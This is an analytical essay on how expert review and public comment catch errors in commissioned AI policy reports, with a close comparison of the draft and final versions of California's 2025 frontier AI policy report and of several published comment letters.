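# Public comment and external review as quality control for commissioned AI policy reports

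## What draft review and public comment are meant to check

A commissioned report is one that a government or an international body asks named experts to write, with those experts responsible for its content. Several governments have commissioned reports on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of such models, and asked three scholars to lead a report on how the state might govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight policy principles and states that its contributors acted in their own capacity, not as representatives of their institutions. The International AI Safety Report, which an international team of scientists writes for governments, is also a commissioned report.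 Outsiders read drafts of both reports before the final texts appeared.

Officials rely on these reports. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, SB 53, the narrower bill that followed in 2025, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", although Bommasani and colleagues had declined to argue for or against any particular legislation. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) name the working group that produced the report. The governor had asked for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to a California State Senate press release from the senator who wrote both bills, so scientific accuracy was part of the commission.

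Reports also draw on one another. The California report, for example, takes its definition of artificial general intelligence from the International AI Safety Report. A mistake about evidence can therefore pass from a report into a committee paper, a bill or another report. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers along the way open the cited studies, but probably few do. The California report lists more than 130 references, and officials commission experts partly so that they don't have to read the studies themselves.

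### Who reads the draft

In expert review, the authors or their secretariat invite people to read a draft for their knowledge. In stakeholder review, they invite companies, civil society groups or government nominees. In public comment, anyone may send a written response to a published draft.

| | Who reads | Who chose them | What they see | Whether the authors must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
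| Expert review | Specialists | The authors, their secretariat or an outside body | Usually an unpublished draft, sometimes with set questions and background data | Only where the rules of the commissioning body require it |
| Stakeholder review | Companies, civil society groups, government nominees | The authors or secretariat pick the organisations, which often pick the reader | A draft or parts of one, often in confidence | Seldom by rule, though a government that pays for the report can insist |
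| Public comment | Anyone with the time and interest | Nobody | The published draft | For a commissioned report, usually not |

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued to federal agencies in December 2004, distinguishes peer review, meaning review by independent specialists, from public comment and stakeholder processes. Agencies choose peer reviewers for their expertise, after checking their independence and conflicts of interest. The Office gives two reasons why a comment period cannot replace peer review. Some experts, especially the most knowledgeable in a field, may never file a comment, and an open call does not ensure that any qualified, impartial specialist has read the draft critically. Both reasons concern who takes part, and neither rules out that a member of the public may find a mistake the specialists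 missed.

The bulletin applies to information that represents a federal agency's official view, and to outside work only when an agency plans to disseminate it, so it does not bind a report like California's. It does serve as a standard of comparison for commissioned reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still cites it in *Peer Review*, a web page updated in May 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025) announced further guidance the following month, under an executive order that directs agencies to strengthen "merit-based peer review" among other practices.

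The Office of Management and Budget defines "balance" among reviewers as a range of respected scientific views, and explicitly not of stakeholder or political interests. It also tells agencies to avoid using the same reviewer for successive assessments. That is difficult in frontier AI because the field is small. For example, Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and is also one of the 24 people whom Bommasani and colleagues list as reviewers of their March 2025 draft. Reviewers from such a small field are well informed, but they know the same papers and may share the same blind spots.

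Stakeholder review has a different purpose. EPA (2016), the agency's peer review handbook for its staff, describes stakeholder involvement as work with a select set of people or groups who have a stake in the outcome or want to influence the agency's direction. The process usually aims for general agreement among them. That aim suits a negotiation better than a fact check, because industry and campaigners can both accept a wrong figure. Under the handbook, an expert who advised on a document while staff were developing it generally no longer counts as independent and should not review it.

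Readers of a draft also differ in the background and instructions they receive. For the most important federal assessments, agencies must give peer reviewers enough background on the key studies and models to follow the data and assumptions. Reviewers also receive a "charge", a written set of questions, and the Office of Management and Budget holds that peer review works best when the charge points to specific technical issues. Public commenters may write about anything, while a reviewer who works through set questions may miss a mistake that lies outside them.

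An agency may have experts review a draft before the public does, so that the public sees a sounder version, or it may run both reviews at once and pass on to the experts any comments that raise significant scientific points. Either way, review takes time. EPA allows several months for individual written reviews and more than a year for review by a panel of the National Academy of Sciences. California published its final report three months after its draft.

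Federal rules impose only a limited duty to respond to reviewers. The Office of Management and Budget requires a written response to peer reviewers only for "highly influential scientific assessments", which are those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest across agencies. For less influential documents, agencies should consider writing one. EPA treats a review as incomplete until staff have either acted on each comment or given reasons for not doing so, but notes that its policy creates no legal requirement to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005) also listed uncertainty about how much discretion agencies would have over when to hold a review and what kind to use.

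### Errors of evidence and positions

An evidential error is a mistake in a report's account of what the evidence is or shows. There are five main kinds, and the examples here are invented.

- A wrong citation: the authors credit a survey of hospitals to a paper that contains no survey.
- A misreported result: researchers found that 12 of 40 chatbots gave out private addresses, and the authors put the share at 40 percent.
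- An outdated fact: the authors write that no country obliges developers to report accidents, two months after one country began to.
- An unsupported inference: the authors take a trial with 60 university students as proof that voters in general cannot recognise machine-written text.
- An omitted contrary study: the authors cite a trial in which warning labels slowed the spread of faked images, and leave out a larger one in which labels had no effect.

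Different readers catch different kinds of error. Anybody with patience and access to the cited paper can find a wrong citation or a misreported result. A company lawyer or civil servant who follows the subject week by week may be quicker than a professor to notice an outdated fact. Spotting an unsupported inference takes some training in methods. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the reader must already know the missing study.

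Peer review, as the Office of Management and Budget describes it, suits the harder kinds of error. Reviewers typically judge the methods and whether the conclusions follow from the analysis, and they can identify oversights and omissions. The Office does not list checking citations against sources among their tasks. EPA assigns the accuracy and completeness of data to quality assurance, a separate process that staff should document before peer review begins. A team of academics writing for a governor may have no such process, so its clerical mistakes can reach reviewers who each assume that someone else has checked the footnotes.

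A position is a statement of what the commenter wants the report to recommend, stress or leave out, such as "The state should license large models." No source could show it to be true or false. The bulletin's own history includes a real example. The Office put two successive drafts out for public comment, received 187 responses to the first and 57 to the second, and then made what it called minor revisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of these was a requirement to disclose who the peer reviewers are. No study could prove that requirement correct or mistaken, because its value depends on how one weighs openness against the candour of anonymous reviewers. Changing a text on such grounds is a legitimate use of public comment, but it does not correct an error.

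Who sent a comment does not determine whether it corrects an error or states a position. A company that complains that a draft misdescribes its safety policy has an interest in the matter but may be right, and the authors can check the text of the policy. A disinterested professor who wants more emphasis on competition is stating a position. Many comments do both. "Your figure for audit costs is ten years old, so drop the recommendation on audits" combines a correction with a demand, and the authors can update the figure and keep the recommendation.

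Complaints about omissions can be hard to classify. Leaving out a study is an evidential error if the study would show that a sentence in the report is false or too confident. But a complaint that a whole topic is missing usually expresses a position on what the report should cover. For example, Bommasani and colleagues state that they do not cover the effects of AI on work or of data centres on the environment. A commenter who wants a chapter on jobs disagrees with their choice of scope, and no source could show that choice to be wrong.

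Many complaints fall somewhere between pointing out an error and asking for a different emphasis. Suppose a campaign group wants a draft to cite six papers on discrimination, and a company wants it to cite the company's own evaluation. These sources are relevant, and leaving them out makes no sentence in the draft false, but it may tilt the overall picture. A workable test is to ask the commenter which claim would have to change, and how. A commenter who can't name one is asking for a change of emphasis. The test isn't perfect, because a one-sided selection of evidence can mislead even when every sentence is true.

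The Office of Management and Budget draws a similar line: reviewers may advise on whether a judgment from the evidence is reasonable, but the government decides how much uncertainty is acceptable and how much precaution to build in. That line is harder to maintain for frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of AI evaluation immature, so they count historical cases, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside empirical studies. Sources can inform a judgment about whether the early internet is a good guide to governing AI, but they will seldom settle it.

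### From a mistake to a correction

For review to correct an error, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it, and the authors have to act. The chance of a correction is the product of the three:

P(correction) = P(notice) × P(report, given notice) × P(act, given report)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which looks alarming, the product is 0.24, and about three errors in four survive.

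Adding readers mainly raises the chance that someone notices an error. If each of *n* readers independently has a chance *p* of noticing a given error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1 and 24 readers, that is 92 percent. But readers of long reports tend to divide the work, and federal agencies may assign different reviewers to different chapters. If the 24 readers are split evenly across six chapters, only four read each chapter, and the chance falls to 34 percent. Readers with similar training also tend to miss the same errors, so their chances aren't independent and the figure is lower still.

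A reader who notices an error may not report it because it seems too small or falls outside the questions the reader was asked to address. A company also has little reason to point out a mistake that makes its product look better, and a campaign group has little reason to correct an exaggerated risk. Readers with opposing interests partly offset this, provided that both sides read the same passage closely.

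Authors have to judge each reported error, and they may have good reason to reject the report. The Office of Management and Budget says peer review does not always lead to changes, either because the draft was already in excellent shape or because the authors disagree with the reviewer. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from neglect unless the authors publish the comments and their replies. Revision can also introduce new mistakes, since nobody has reviewed the sentences added in response. EPA notes that agencies sometimes hold a second review when a document has changed significantly after the first.

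Direct evidence on how well draft review and public comment work was long missing. The National Research Council's *Peer-Review Practices at EPA* (2000) reported that there had been some study of peer review for journal articles, but no rigorous study of peer review for regulatory documents or the science behind them. It added that public debate on the subject often relied on "strong opinion, self-interest, and selected anecdotal evidence". Anyone who wants to judge the review of commissioned reports still has to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which covers part of how mistakes are found and corrected.

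Comparing a draft with the final text shows where the authors made changes, but it doesn't show who prompted them or reveal errors that stayed in both versions. A comment-and-response record is a published list of every comment, the authors' reply, and what they did about it. It doesn't include anything readers noticed but didn't report.

Noticing errors is the step of review that is hardest to study from documents, so researchers study it mainly through experiments. They deliberately put errors into a manuscript and count how many the reviewers find. Because the researchers know every planted error, they can calculate a detection rate, which they couldn't do from an archive of real comments. The rate combines noticing with reporting, since a reviewer who saw a mistake but didn't write it down counts as having missed it. Most of these experiments use journal manuscripts, so applying their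 results to a hundred-page policy report takes some caution.

Statistical studies of consultations examine the last step, in which comments change the text. Researchers code large numbers of comments by sender and request, then test whose requests the final text reflects. Unless they code errors separately from positions, they can't tell whether a high success rate for industry means that companies exert influence or that they send better corrections. Case reports of errors discovered after publication show that the process failed at some step, but rarely which one, because the record is the same whether a reviewer missed the mistake or noticed it and said nothing. These cases also can't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered.

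## California's 2025 report: the draft compared with the final text

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft, a final text and a list of the main changes between them. Its work began on 29 September 2024, when Governor Newsom asked for help from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The three co-leads announced their plan that December in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They would share a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and publish the final report by summer. In between, they would hold "stakeholder activities", which might include workshops, remote sessions and written comments. They kept to the timetable, but their later account of the feedback covers only written submissions.

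### Expert review, then three weeks of comment

Bommasani and colleagues name 24 invited experts who reviewed the draft in an initial round, before the co-leads asked for wider feedback. Ten of the 24 list UC Berkeley as an affiliation, and four of those list the college where Chayes is dean. Another four list Harvard Law School. None lists an AI company. Two reviewers, Arvind Narayanan and Ion Stoica, co-wrote a 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy with all three co-leads, and the report cites that paper for its general approach. These two were therefore especially likely to share the authors' blind spots.

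The working group published the reviewers' names but not their comments. Any mistakes they caught before the draft went online on 18 March 2025 were already gone from it. Comparing that draft with the final text therefore shows only what changed afterwards, through public comment and the authors' own revision, and not what the first round of expert review achieved.

The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), a press release of 18 March, invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to comment on the draft. They had three weeks, until 8 April. The draft had 41 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). The Computing Community Consortium's *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (2025) passed the invitation to computing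 researchers on 31 March, so those who first heard of it there had eight days, which is enough time to read the draft and form an opinion but not to check many of the references.

The feedback form didn't encourage checking either. It had five questions, all optional:

- what respondents found valuable in the draft's structure, which questions interested them most and how they might use the report
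- which factors they saw affecting California's path in AI governance, with room for comments on particular sections
- on which topics they saw difficulty in reaching scientific consensus, and how to bridge the gaps
- what people could do to use frontier AI for Californians' benefit
- which published resources they wanted to share

The feedback form had no question about mistakes in the draft. Respondents could point out an omitted study under the request for published resources, and could offer corrections when commenting on sections. But most of the questions were about opinions or priorities, and such questions generally elicit positions rather than corrections. A respondent who had found a misreported figure would have had to decide where on the form to report it.

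The working group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. These shares are approximate because respondents chose their own category and could leave the question blank. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel gives the total as "over one hundred" in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, but the group's own count is the safer figure. The group promised on the form not to publish or attribute individual responses. Some respondents published their own, including Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), who had sent *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* on the day of the deadline.

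The final report appeared on 17 June, ten weeks after comments closed. Field (2025), in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* (The Verge), gives its length as 52 pages, eleven more than the draft. The summary of feedback and a copy of the form take up about seven of the extra pages, which leaves around four for additions to the argument and references.

### How the authors summarised the comments

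Bommasani and colleagues divide the feedback into requests for clarification, criticism of the content and topics outside the report's scope. They omit the praise to save space. They use words such as "some", "several" and "many" rather than counts, so readers cannot tell whether a criticism came from three respondents or thirty.

Most of the requests for clarification concerned terms and purpose. Respondents were unsure what "evidence-based policy" meant when developers hold most of the evidence, how "frontier AI" differed from "foundation models", and what the governor had asked the group to do. Other comments pointed to developments that went beyond the draft's description of current AI, including evidence of risks, companies' safety frameworks and whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. The report files these comments under "clarity", although a complaint that a description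 is outdated may well concern an error in the evidence. It doesn't specify which descriptions respondents thought outdated or whether the authors agreed.

Criticism of the content was more varied. On transparency, some respondents wanted more detail on implementation, and others wanted more disclosures kept from the public. Several objected that the draft didn't define the key terms for adverse event reporting, a system that collects reports of harm after a model's release. Everyone who wrote about thresholds based on computing power accepted that they have serious flaws, but some still considered them necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

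A few criticisms mixed fact and judgment. The draft drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuel companies that had hidden what they knew about the harm they caused. Some respondents replied that AI companies are more cooperative than those industries were because they publish safety reports, release open models and invite outside testing. Anyone can check whether a company publishes safety reports, but deciding whether this makes the historical comparison unfair takes judgment. Others objected that the case studies mostly described policy successes and left out failures. This omission could be an evidential error if the missing failures would weaken one of the draft's lessons, but the summary doesn't name the cases that respondents proposed.

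The California Report on Frontier AI Policy calls these criticisms valuable but adds that its authors hold "different views on many of these critiques". It doesn't identify which ones they reject or give their reasons, so even a respondent who reported a mistake can't tell whether they rejected the comment or overlooked it.

The authors placed comments on jobs and training, public research funding, open models and the state's capacity to regulate under "future directions". They attribute the report's limits to their reading of the governor's request. None of these comments, as summarised, identifies a false statement in the draft.

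### The list of changes

The report then lists the substantive changes to each of its parts. The list can be split into 27 items, though another reader might divide it slightly differently. An item counts here as altered emphasis if the report describes it as strengthening or stressing something, and as an added consideration if it adds a new point without new evidence about AI.

| Part of the report | Altered emphasis | Added consideration | Other |
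|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | State policy in relation to other jurisdictions, especially the federal government | Geopolitics and national competitiveness | New evidence: paragraphs on the risks of frontier AI |
| Context | Inducements and deterrents in regulation; building safety into early designs; incentives for everyone involved, not only developers | State and federal roles in the historical cases; AI that developers use in-house; industry's competing incentives | None |
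| Transparency | Openness and its relation to transparency; disclosure with a clear purpose | First Amendment challenges; harmonised rules; monitoring of economic effects; safety cases; whistleblowers who are not employees; use of existing technical infrastructure | Clarification: safe harbours protect outside researchers, not AI companies |
| Adverse event reporting | A narrow initial definition of reportable events | Reporting fatigue; immunity for people who report aviation incidents | None |
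| Scoping | Criticism of thresholds based only on training compute; the need to update thresholds | Kinds of impact beyond the number of users; distillation; algorithmic efficiency; models derived from other models | None |

Of the 27 items, sixteen are added considerations, nine are changes of emphasis, one adds new evidence and one is a clarification. The authors present none of them as correcting a mistake in the March draft, such as a wrong figure, date, citation or reported result.

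This doesn't prove that they corrected nothing. They list only substantive changes, so they may have fixed a misspelt name or a wrong year without recording it. The draft may also have contained few errors by March, because its authors know the field and 24 experts had already read it. The final report still contains some errors. Its scoping chapter, for instance, cites a 2024 work by Wright and colleagues that is missing from the reference list. Unless the revision introduced all of these errors, the draft contained some too. The most likely explanation is that specialists had read the argument before publication, few people had the time or a reason to check the notes, and any small corrections went unrecorded.

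Three changes come closest to corrections. One clarifies the term "safe harbour". The draft recommended a safe harbour for outside researchers who test AI models, meaning protection from being banned or sued by the developer. The term can also mean protection for developers, so a footnote in the final report explains that the recommendation refers to researchers and that proposals to protect developers are separate. The footnote doesn't withdraw any statement, but it may matter in practice, because a legislator who misread the term could have cited the report in support of a legal shield for companies.

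The First Amendment item is harder to classify. In the United States, a law that forces companies to publish information may violate their freedom of speech. The final report now acknowledges this and explains that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. If the draft recommended mandatory disclosure without mentioning the legal risk, it was too confident about what the state could require, which is close to an evidential error. However, the authors describe the change as an acknowledgement of challenges and don't identify any earlier claim as too strong.

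### Four revised passages

The final report's list of changes doesn't include the old wording. Readers' March and April descriptions of the draft show which ideas it already contained, but not whether a given sentence was reworded. The publication dates of cited sources also help, because any passage in the final text that cites a document from May must be new.

#### Evidence of risk

In the final introduction, Bommasani and colleagues claim that, "even since the release of the draft", evidence has grown that AI could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems. They support this mainly with system cards and model cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a model.

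Some of these documents came out before the draft and some after. In late February 2025, about three weeks before the draft, OpenAI rated a system as medium risk for such weapons, for cybersecurity and for acting without human oversight, and Anthropic warned that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. In April OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic described the safeguards it had added to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The April and May material must be new to the final text. It is unclear whether the February material is also new, because the report states only that "multiple paragraphs" were added. If it is, adding it repaired an omission, and respondents had complained that the draft's account of risk was out of date. If it was already in the draft, the change was simply an update.

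The final text updates the draft selectively. Its introduction still lists leading models from "March 2025", including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although a later passage discusses that model's successor. The list is still accurate because it is dated. The final text also still describes the evidence for the more speculative risks as "inconclusive", a few paragraphs before it reports how much that evidence has grown. Evidence can grow and remain inconclusive, but legislators who read only one of these statements will come away with different impressions depending on which one they read.

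The new paragraphs also appear to contain a new mistake. According to the final text, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Taken literally, this means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary, which is no reason to add them. The sentence should say that Anthropic could not rule out that they *were* needed. It relies on a document from May, so neither the early expert readers nor anyone who used the form before the deadline could have seen it. The final text mentions no second round of outside review. The same passage also includes the statement that OpenAI's o3 model outperforms 94 percent of expert virologists, without noting that the cited paper describes a question-and-answer test. The most recent evidence, which officials are likely to find most striking, therefore received the least outside scrutiny.

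#### Compute thresholds

A threshold determines which companies or models a law covers. Many AI rules base theirs on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union, for example, treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk by default. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but they can infer little from it about how people will use the model.

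The draft already acknowledged that thresholds need regular updating, and *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), one of LawAI's submissions, praised it for doing so. The final text strengthened this point with a firm rule that cost-based thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". It suggests using compute at most as an easy first filter, before a closer look at a model's risks and effects. Field also judged that the authors had taken a firmer position than in March.

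The final report added two technical reasons against compute thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. And when a model is trained on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, it is hard to decide how much of the other model's compute to count towards it. Both points strengthen the argument, but neither shows that the draft had misstated anything. Respondents had disagreed about how firmly to reject compute thresholds, and the final report moved towards the critics. That was a choice between positions, though the final report gave better technical grounds for it.

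#### Whistleblowers

The draft also recommended a law to protect whistleblowers, as TCAI, an advocacy group for AI transparency, noted in the week of the release in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*. The change the authors record is an added reference to people who are not employees.

The final text calls it a central question whether whistleblower protections should extend beyond employees to others, such as contractors. It says wider coverage could improve accountability but would require developers to have more reporting channels and legal arrangements. It doesn't recommend an answer. The report took in concerns from both people who wanted contractors covered and people worried about the burden on developers.

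Respondents had also asked how new protections would relate to existing ones. The final report has a paragraph on this, which explains that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most foundation models. The report's list of changes doesn't include this paragraph. It may have already been in the draft, or it may have seemed too minor to list, so readers can't tell from the list whether the comments led to it.

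#### Adverse event reporting

TCAI found that the draft also recommended requiring reports of adverse events. Respondents asked for precise definitions of terms such as "incident" and "harm". The final text doesn't define a reportable event. It puts more weight on starting with a narrow set of harms, so that many minor reports don't hide the serious ones, and on widening the criteria later.

This advice doesn't fit easily with an earlier passage in the same chapter, which calls for criteria that are tailored but broad enough to include unforeseen risks. A legislator could reconcile the two by starting narrow and reviewing the criteria often, as the report suggests. Until the criteria are updated, however, a new kind of harm could fall outside the first definition and go unreported. This is a practical trade-off, and no source shows that either version is mistaken.

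The remaining additions are small. The authors warn that several separate reporting systems could tire out the people who must file reports. Their list of changes also includes a reference to immunity in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which encourages pilots and others to report incidents by protecting them from some penalties. But the chapter mentions immunity only in a footnote, which attributes it instead to systems run by the National Transportation Safety Board. In the main text, the authors correctly explain that NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration. If they added the footnote during revision, as their list suggests, this is another error introduced after outside readers had finished.

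### Why the changes can't be credited to comment

The report gives three reasons for its revisions: further review, feedback and the rapid pace of change in the field. It applies these to the revisions as a whole and doesn't link any single change to a particular reason. The California Governor's Office's press release on the final report, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), credits "robust public participation in the drafting process" and says the final text incorporates public feedback. Some of the text probably does, but the published documents don't show how much.

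In a few cases, dates rule out public comment as the source of new evidence in the final text. A comment sent by 8 April couldn't have included a document from May. But a respondent could have asked for newer evidence in general, and the authors could have searched for it two months later, so comment may still have played some part.

Political events may also explain some of the changes. By June, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, told Field that the federal debate had "completely shifted" since the draft. Three of the listed changes concern relations between California, the federal government and other jurisdictions. Respondents had also raised fragmented rules and harmonisation, but Bommasani and colleagues note that several of the comments on California's role arrived before the federal developments. The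 writers would have had good reason to expand this discussion even if nobody had commented.

It is tempting to match requests with changes. In its submission, LawAI named both algorithmic efficiency and distillation as reasons why compute thresholds become outdated, and both appear on the list of additions. But how much such a match proves depends on how likely the authors were to add the point anyway. Let *a* be the chance that a comment persuades them and *b* the chance that they would have added the point without it. If the two are independent, the share of matches in which the comment made the difference is

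*a*(1 − *b*) / [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

If *a* is 0.3 and the authors had only a 5 percent chance of adding an obscure point on their own, the comment made the difference in about 85 percent of matches. That share falls to 17 percent for a familiar point they had a 60 percent chance of adding. These values are invented, but algorithmic efficiency and distillation are surely closer to the familiar end. Researchers had discussed the limits of compute thresholds before the draft appeared, and the authors cite a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker on that subject. Any of the expert reviewers, the 23 named contributors or the other respondents could have raised either point.

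Similar wording is also weak evidence that a comment led to a change. According to the summary of comments, respondents wanted transparency to be "purposeful", and the revised text uses the same word. But the authors wrote both passages and may have used their own word to paraphrase what respondents had put differently. Other changes have no obvious source in the comments. The First Amendment is one of the more consequential additions, but the summary doesn't mention it. A respondent may have raised it in a submission that the authors compressed, or a lawyer on the team may have thought of it.

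Mismatches in the other direction are just as hard to interpret. Respondents objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, and in the final report the authors say they don't mean to equate those companies' motives with those of AI developers. They don't list this statement as a change. They might have added it in response to the objections without recording it, or it might already have been in the draft and failed to satisfy the critics.

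The promise of confidentiality explains why the report doesn't identify who asked for what. The report could still have marked each change as a response to feedback, a result of further review or an update after new events. It could also have included an anonymous list of the factual errors that respondents pointed out, with a note on whether each respondent was right.

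## What commenters on the California draft asked for

Some respondents published the submissions they had sent to California's working group. Six of these, from four organisations, show in detail what the respondents wanted. Three come from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), though Arnold and colleagues, the four staff members who wrote them, state that the opinions are their own and not the institute's. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital world, sent another. *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* comes from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI. The sixth is from The App Association (2025), which represents small software businesses.

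These six are a self-selected minority of the more than 60 submissions, and none comes from a single company or an individual academic. An organisation gains something by publishing a letter that sets out its policy, while somebody who has found a wrong date in a footnote has little reason to publish the correction. The six therefore probably contain more positions and fewer small corrections than the rest, so percentages calculated from them don't describe all the submissions. Even a random sample of six could miss the corrections. If 12 of 60 submissions had reported a factual mistake, there would still be about a one in four chance of drawing six that hadn't.

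### Mostly positions

The main requests divide as follows.

| Submission | Facts and sources | Inferences | Definitions and wording | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI on liability | A climate cost estimate lacks its main assumption | Insurance needs liability behind it; outside risk assessment alone wouldn't have changed oil companies' incentives | None | Present liability as a promising tool; warn against shielding AI companies from it |
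| LawAI on whistleblowers | California's own law is missing | None | Protection shouldn't seem to depend on a breach of company policy | Recommend a government hotline |
| LawAI on thresholds | None | None | Four more criteria for choosing a threshold | Stress regular updating; add exemptions; pair compute with capability tests |
| CDT | First Amendment limits are missing; a company has reportedly broken a promise on disclosure | Brief risk ratings are weak evidence | None | Disclose internal governance; give outside testers early access; report at regular intervals |
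| AI Alliance | Two federal documents on open models | Risk depends on how people use a model | None | Justify new regulation; encourage open models |
| App Association | None | Training data reveals little about performance in use | None | Ten general recommendations for AI policy |

The AI Alliance took the plainest position, writing that "California should generally encourage openness in the development of AI". In response to the form's question about where scientists struggle to reach consensus, the group listed five open-source projects that it promotes, including models for semiconductor engineering and materials science.

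Respondents' positions also conflicted, so no revision could have satisfied all of them. CDT praised the draft's focus on transparency, and TCAI, in *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, also welcomed transparency as a foundation of the framework. But the App Association thought the emphasis on training data "may be excessive".

Only one paragraph of the App Association's seven-page letter addresses anything specific in the draft. The letter refers to the working group as "the agency" and mentions "medical product sponsors", which suggests the writers reused text meant for a health regulator. Their one specific objection is that knowing a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model performs well in practice. That is true, but Bommasani and colleagues give other reasons for disclosing where data comes from: competition, safety, security and copyright. The final text still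 calls for more openness about data.

Requests about definitions were rarer. The draft listed three considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a quantity becomes measurable, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. LawAI asked for four more, "risk-tracking, resilience to circumvention, clarity, and flexibility", but the final version still lists three.

Part of the first proposed criterion appears elsewhere in the final text, which calls training compute a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. LawAI had written that compute "correlates strongly with advanced capabilities". Both statements can be true, because a highly capable model that few people can use may pose less risk than a weaker one on millions of phones.

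LawAI asked for clearer wording on whistleblowers. The draft mentioned conduct that poses a risk and violates company policies but breaks no law. LawAI feared that legislators would read the policy violation as a requirement and protect only employees who report one, which would give companies a reason to keep their policies weak. The final text keeps the phrase. It doesn't make a policy violation a requirement, but a few extra words would have removed the doubt.

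### Complaints about evidence

LawAI made the most useful correction in the six submissions when it pointed out that the draft's overview of existing protections "makes no mention of California's whistleblower protection law", section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. That section protects public and private employees who report a breach of any law or regulation to a government agency or within their company.

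This counts as an evidential error because a specific claim would have to change. Public employees may generally be better protected across the United States, but readers in Sacramento also need to know that California law covers both public and private employees. The omission affects what legislators should do next because, as LawAI explained, a new law protecting AI employees who report lawbreaking would largely duplicate section 1102.5. The gap is in protection for employees who report conduct that endangers the public without breaking any law.

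LawAI suggested inserting a sentence in the draft's subsection on existing protections, so that subsection was already there in March, although its exact wording then is unknown. The final text still doesn't name the California law. After publication, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* made a separate complaint that the recommendations fall short of international best practice.

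Of the six, LawAI comes closest to disputing a reported figure, though the figure concerns climate policy rather than AI. The draft cited the Stern Review, which the British government had commissioned on the economics of climate change, for an estimate that cutting emissions would cost only 1 percent of global GDP a year. According to LawAI, that estimate assumed that governments would choose "the most cost-effective policies", such as a carbon price across the whole economy, and most have not. Readers can check the assumption in the Stern Review. If LawAI is right, the draft and the final text both copy the number correctly but leave out the condition it depends on.

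LawAI also disputed the draft's claim, in the same case study, that third-party risk assessment "could have realigned incentives" for oil companies. It replied that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades and that this alone has not changed the companies' incentives. It suggested saying that assessment could have helped build the case for policies like carbon pricing. The objection is strong but not decisive, since independent findings might have had more effect in the 1970s, before the companies had spent years casting doubt on the science. The final text keeps the claim word for word.

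A disputed inference about insurance is easier to assess. The draft suggested that "incentivizing insurance may mold market forces to better prioritize public safety". LawAI objected that the draft "incorrectly suggests that insurance alone" would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Companies buy liability insurance because they might have to pay for damage. Suppose an accident has a yearly probability *q* and would cost other people an amount *H*, of which courts would make the company pay a share *s*. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the yearly premium is

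premium = *q* × *s* × *H*

With invented values of 1 percent for *q* and $100 million for *H*, the premium is $1 million if the company must pay for all the damage, and a safety measure that halves the risk saves it $500,000 a year. If courts make it pay for a tenth of the damage, the saving falls to $50,000. If it never has to pay, the saving is zero, however dangerous the product. A law requiring insurance wouldn't help in that case, because the insurer would have no claims to pay and so no reason to charge riskier companies more.

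The draft said only that insurance "may" help, and it didn't claim that insurance works without liability. But it left out a necessary condition, which LawAI added in proposed replacement wording that began with "clear liability rules". The final report keeps the original sentence.

Whether legislators should rely on liability at all is a broader question, and the answer depends partly on one's policy views. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, published on LawAI's own website, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argued that both tools have limits. Tech Policy Press (2025) carried a complaint that the final report lacks "any substantive consideration of AI liability". The complaint is largely fair, because although Bommasani and colleagues discuss lawsuits against tobacco companies at some length, they treat them mainly as a cost that more openness could have helped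 the companies avoid.

CDT warned that summary ratings, such as classing a model's overall risk as "low" or "medium", are of limited value without details of the tests. The final report's new paragraphs on risk still cite OpenAI's "Medium" ratings without describing the tests behind them.

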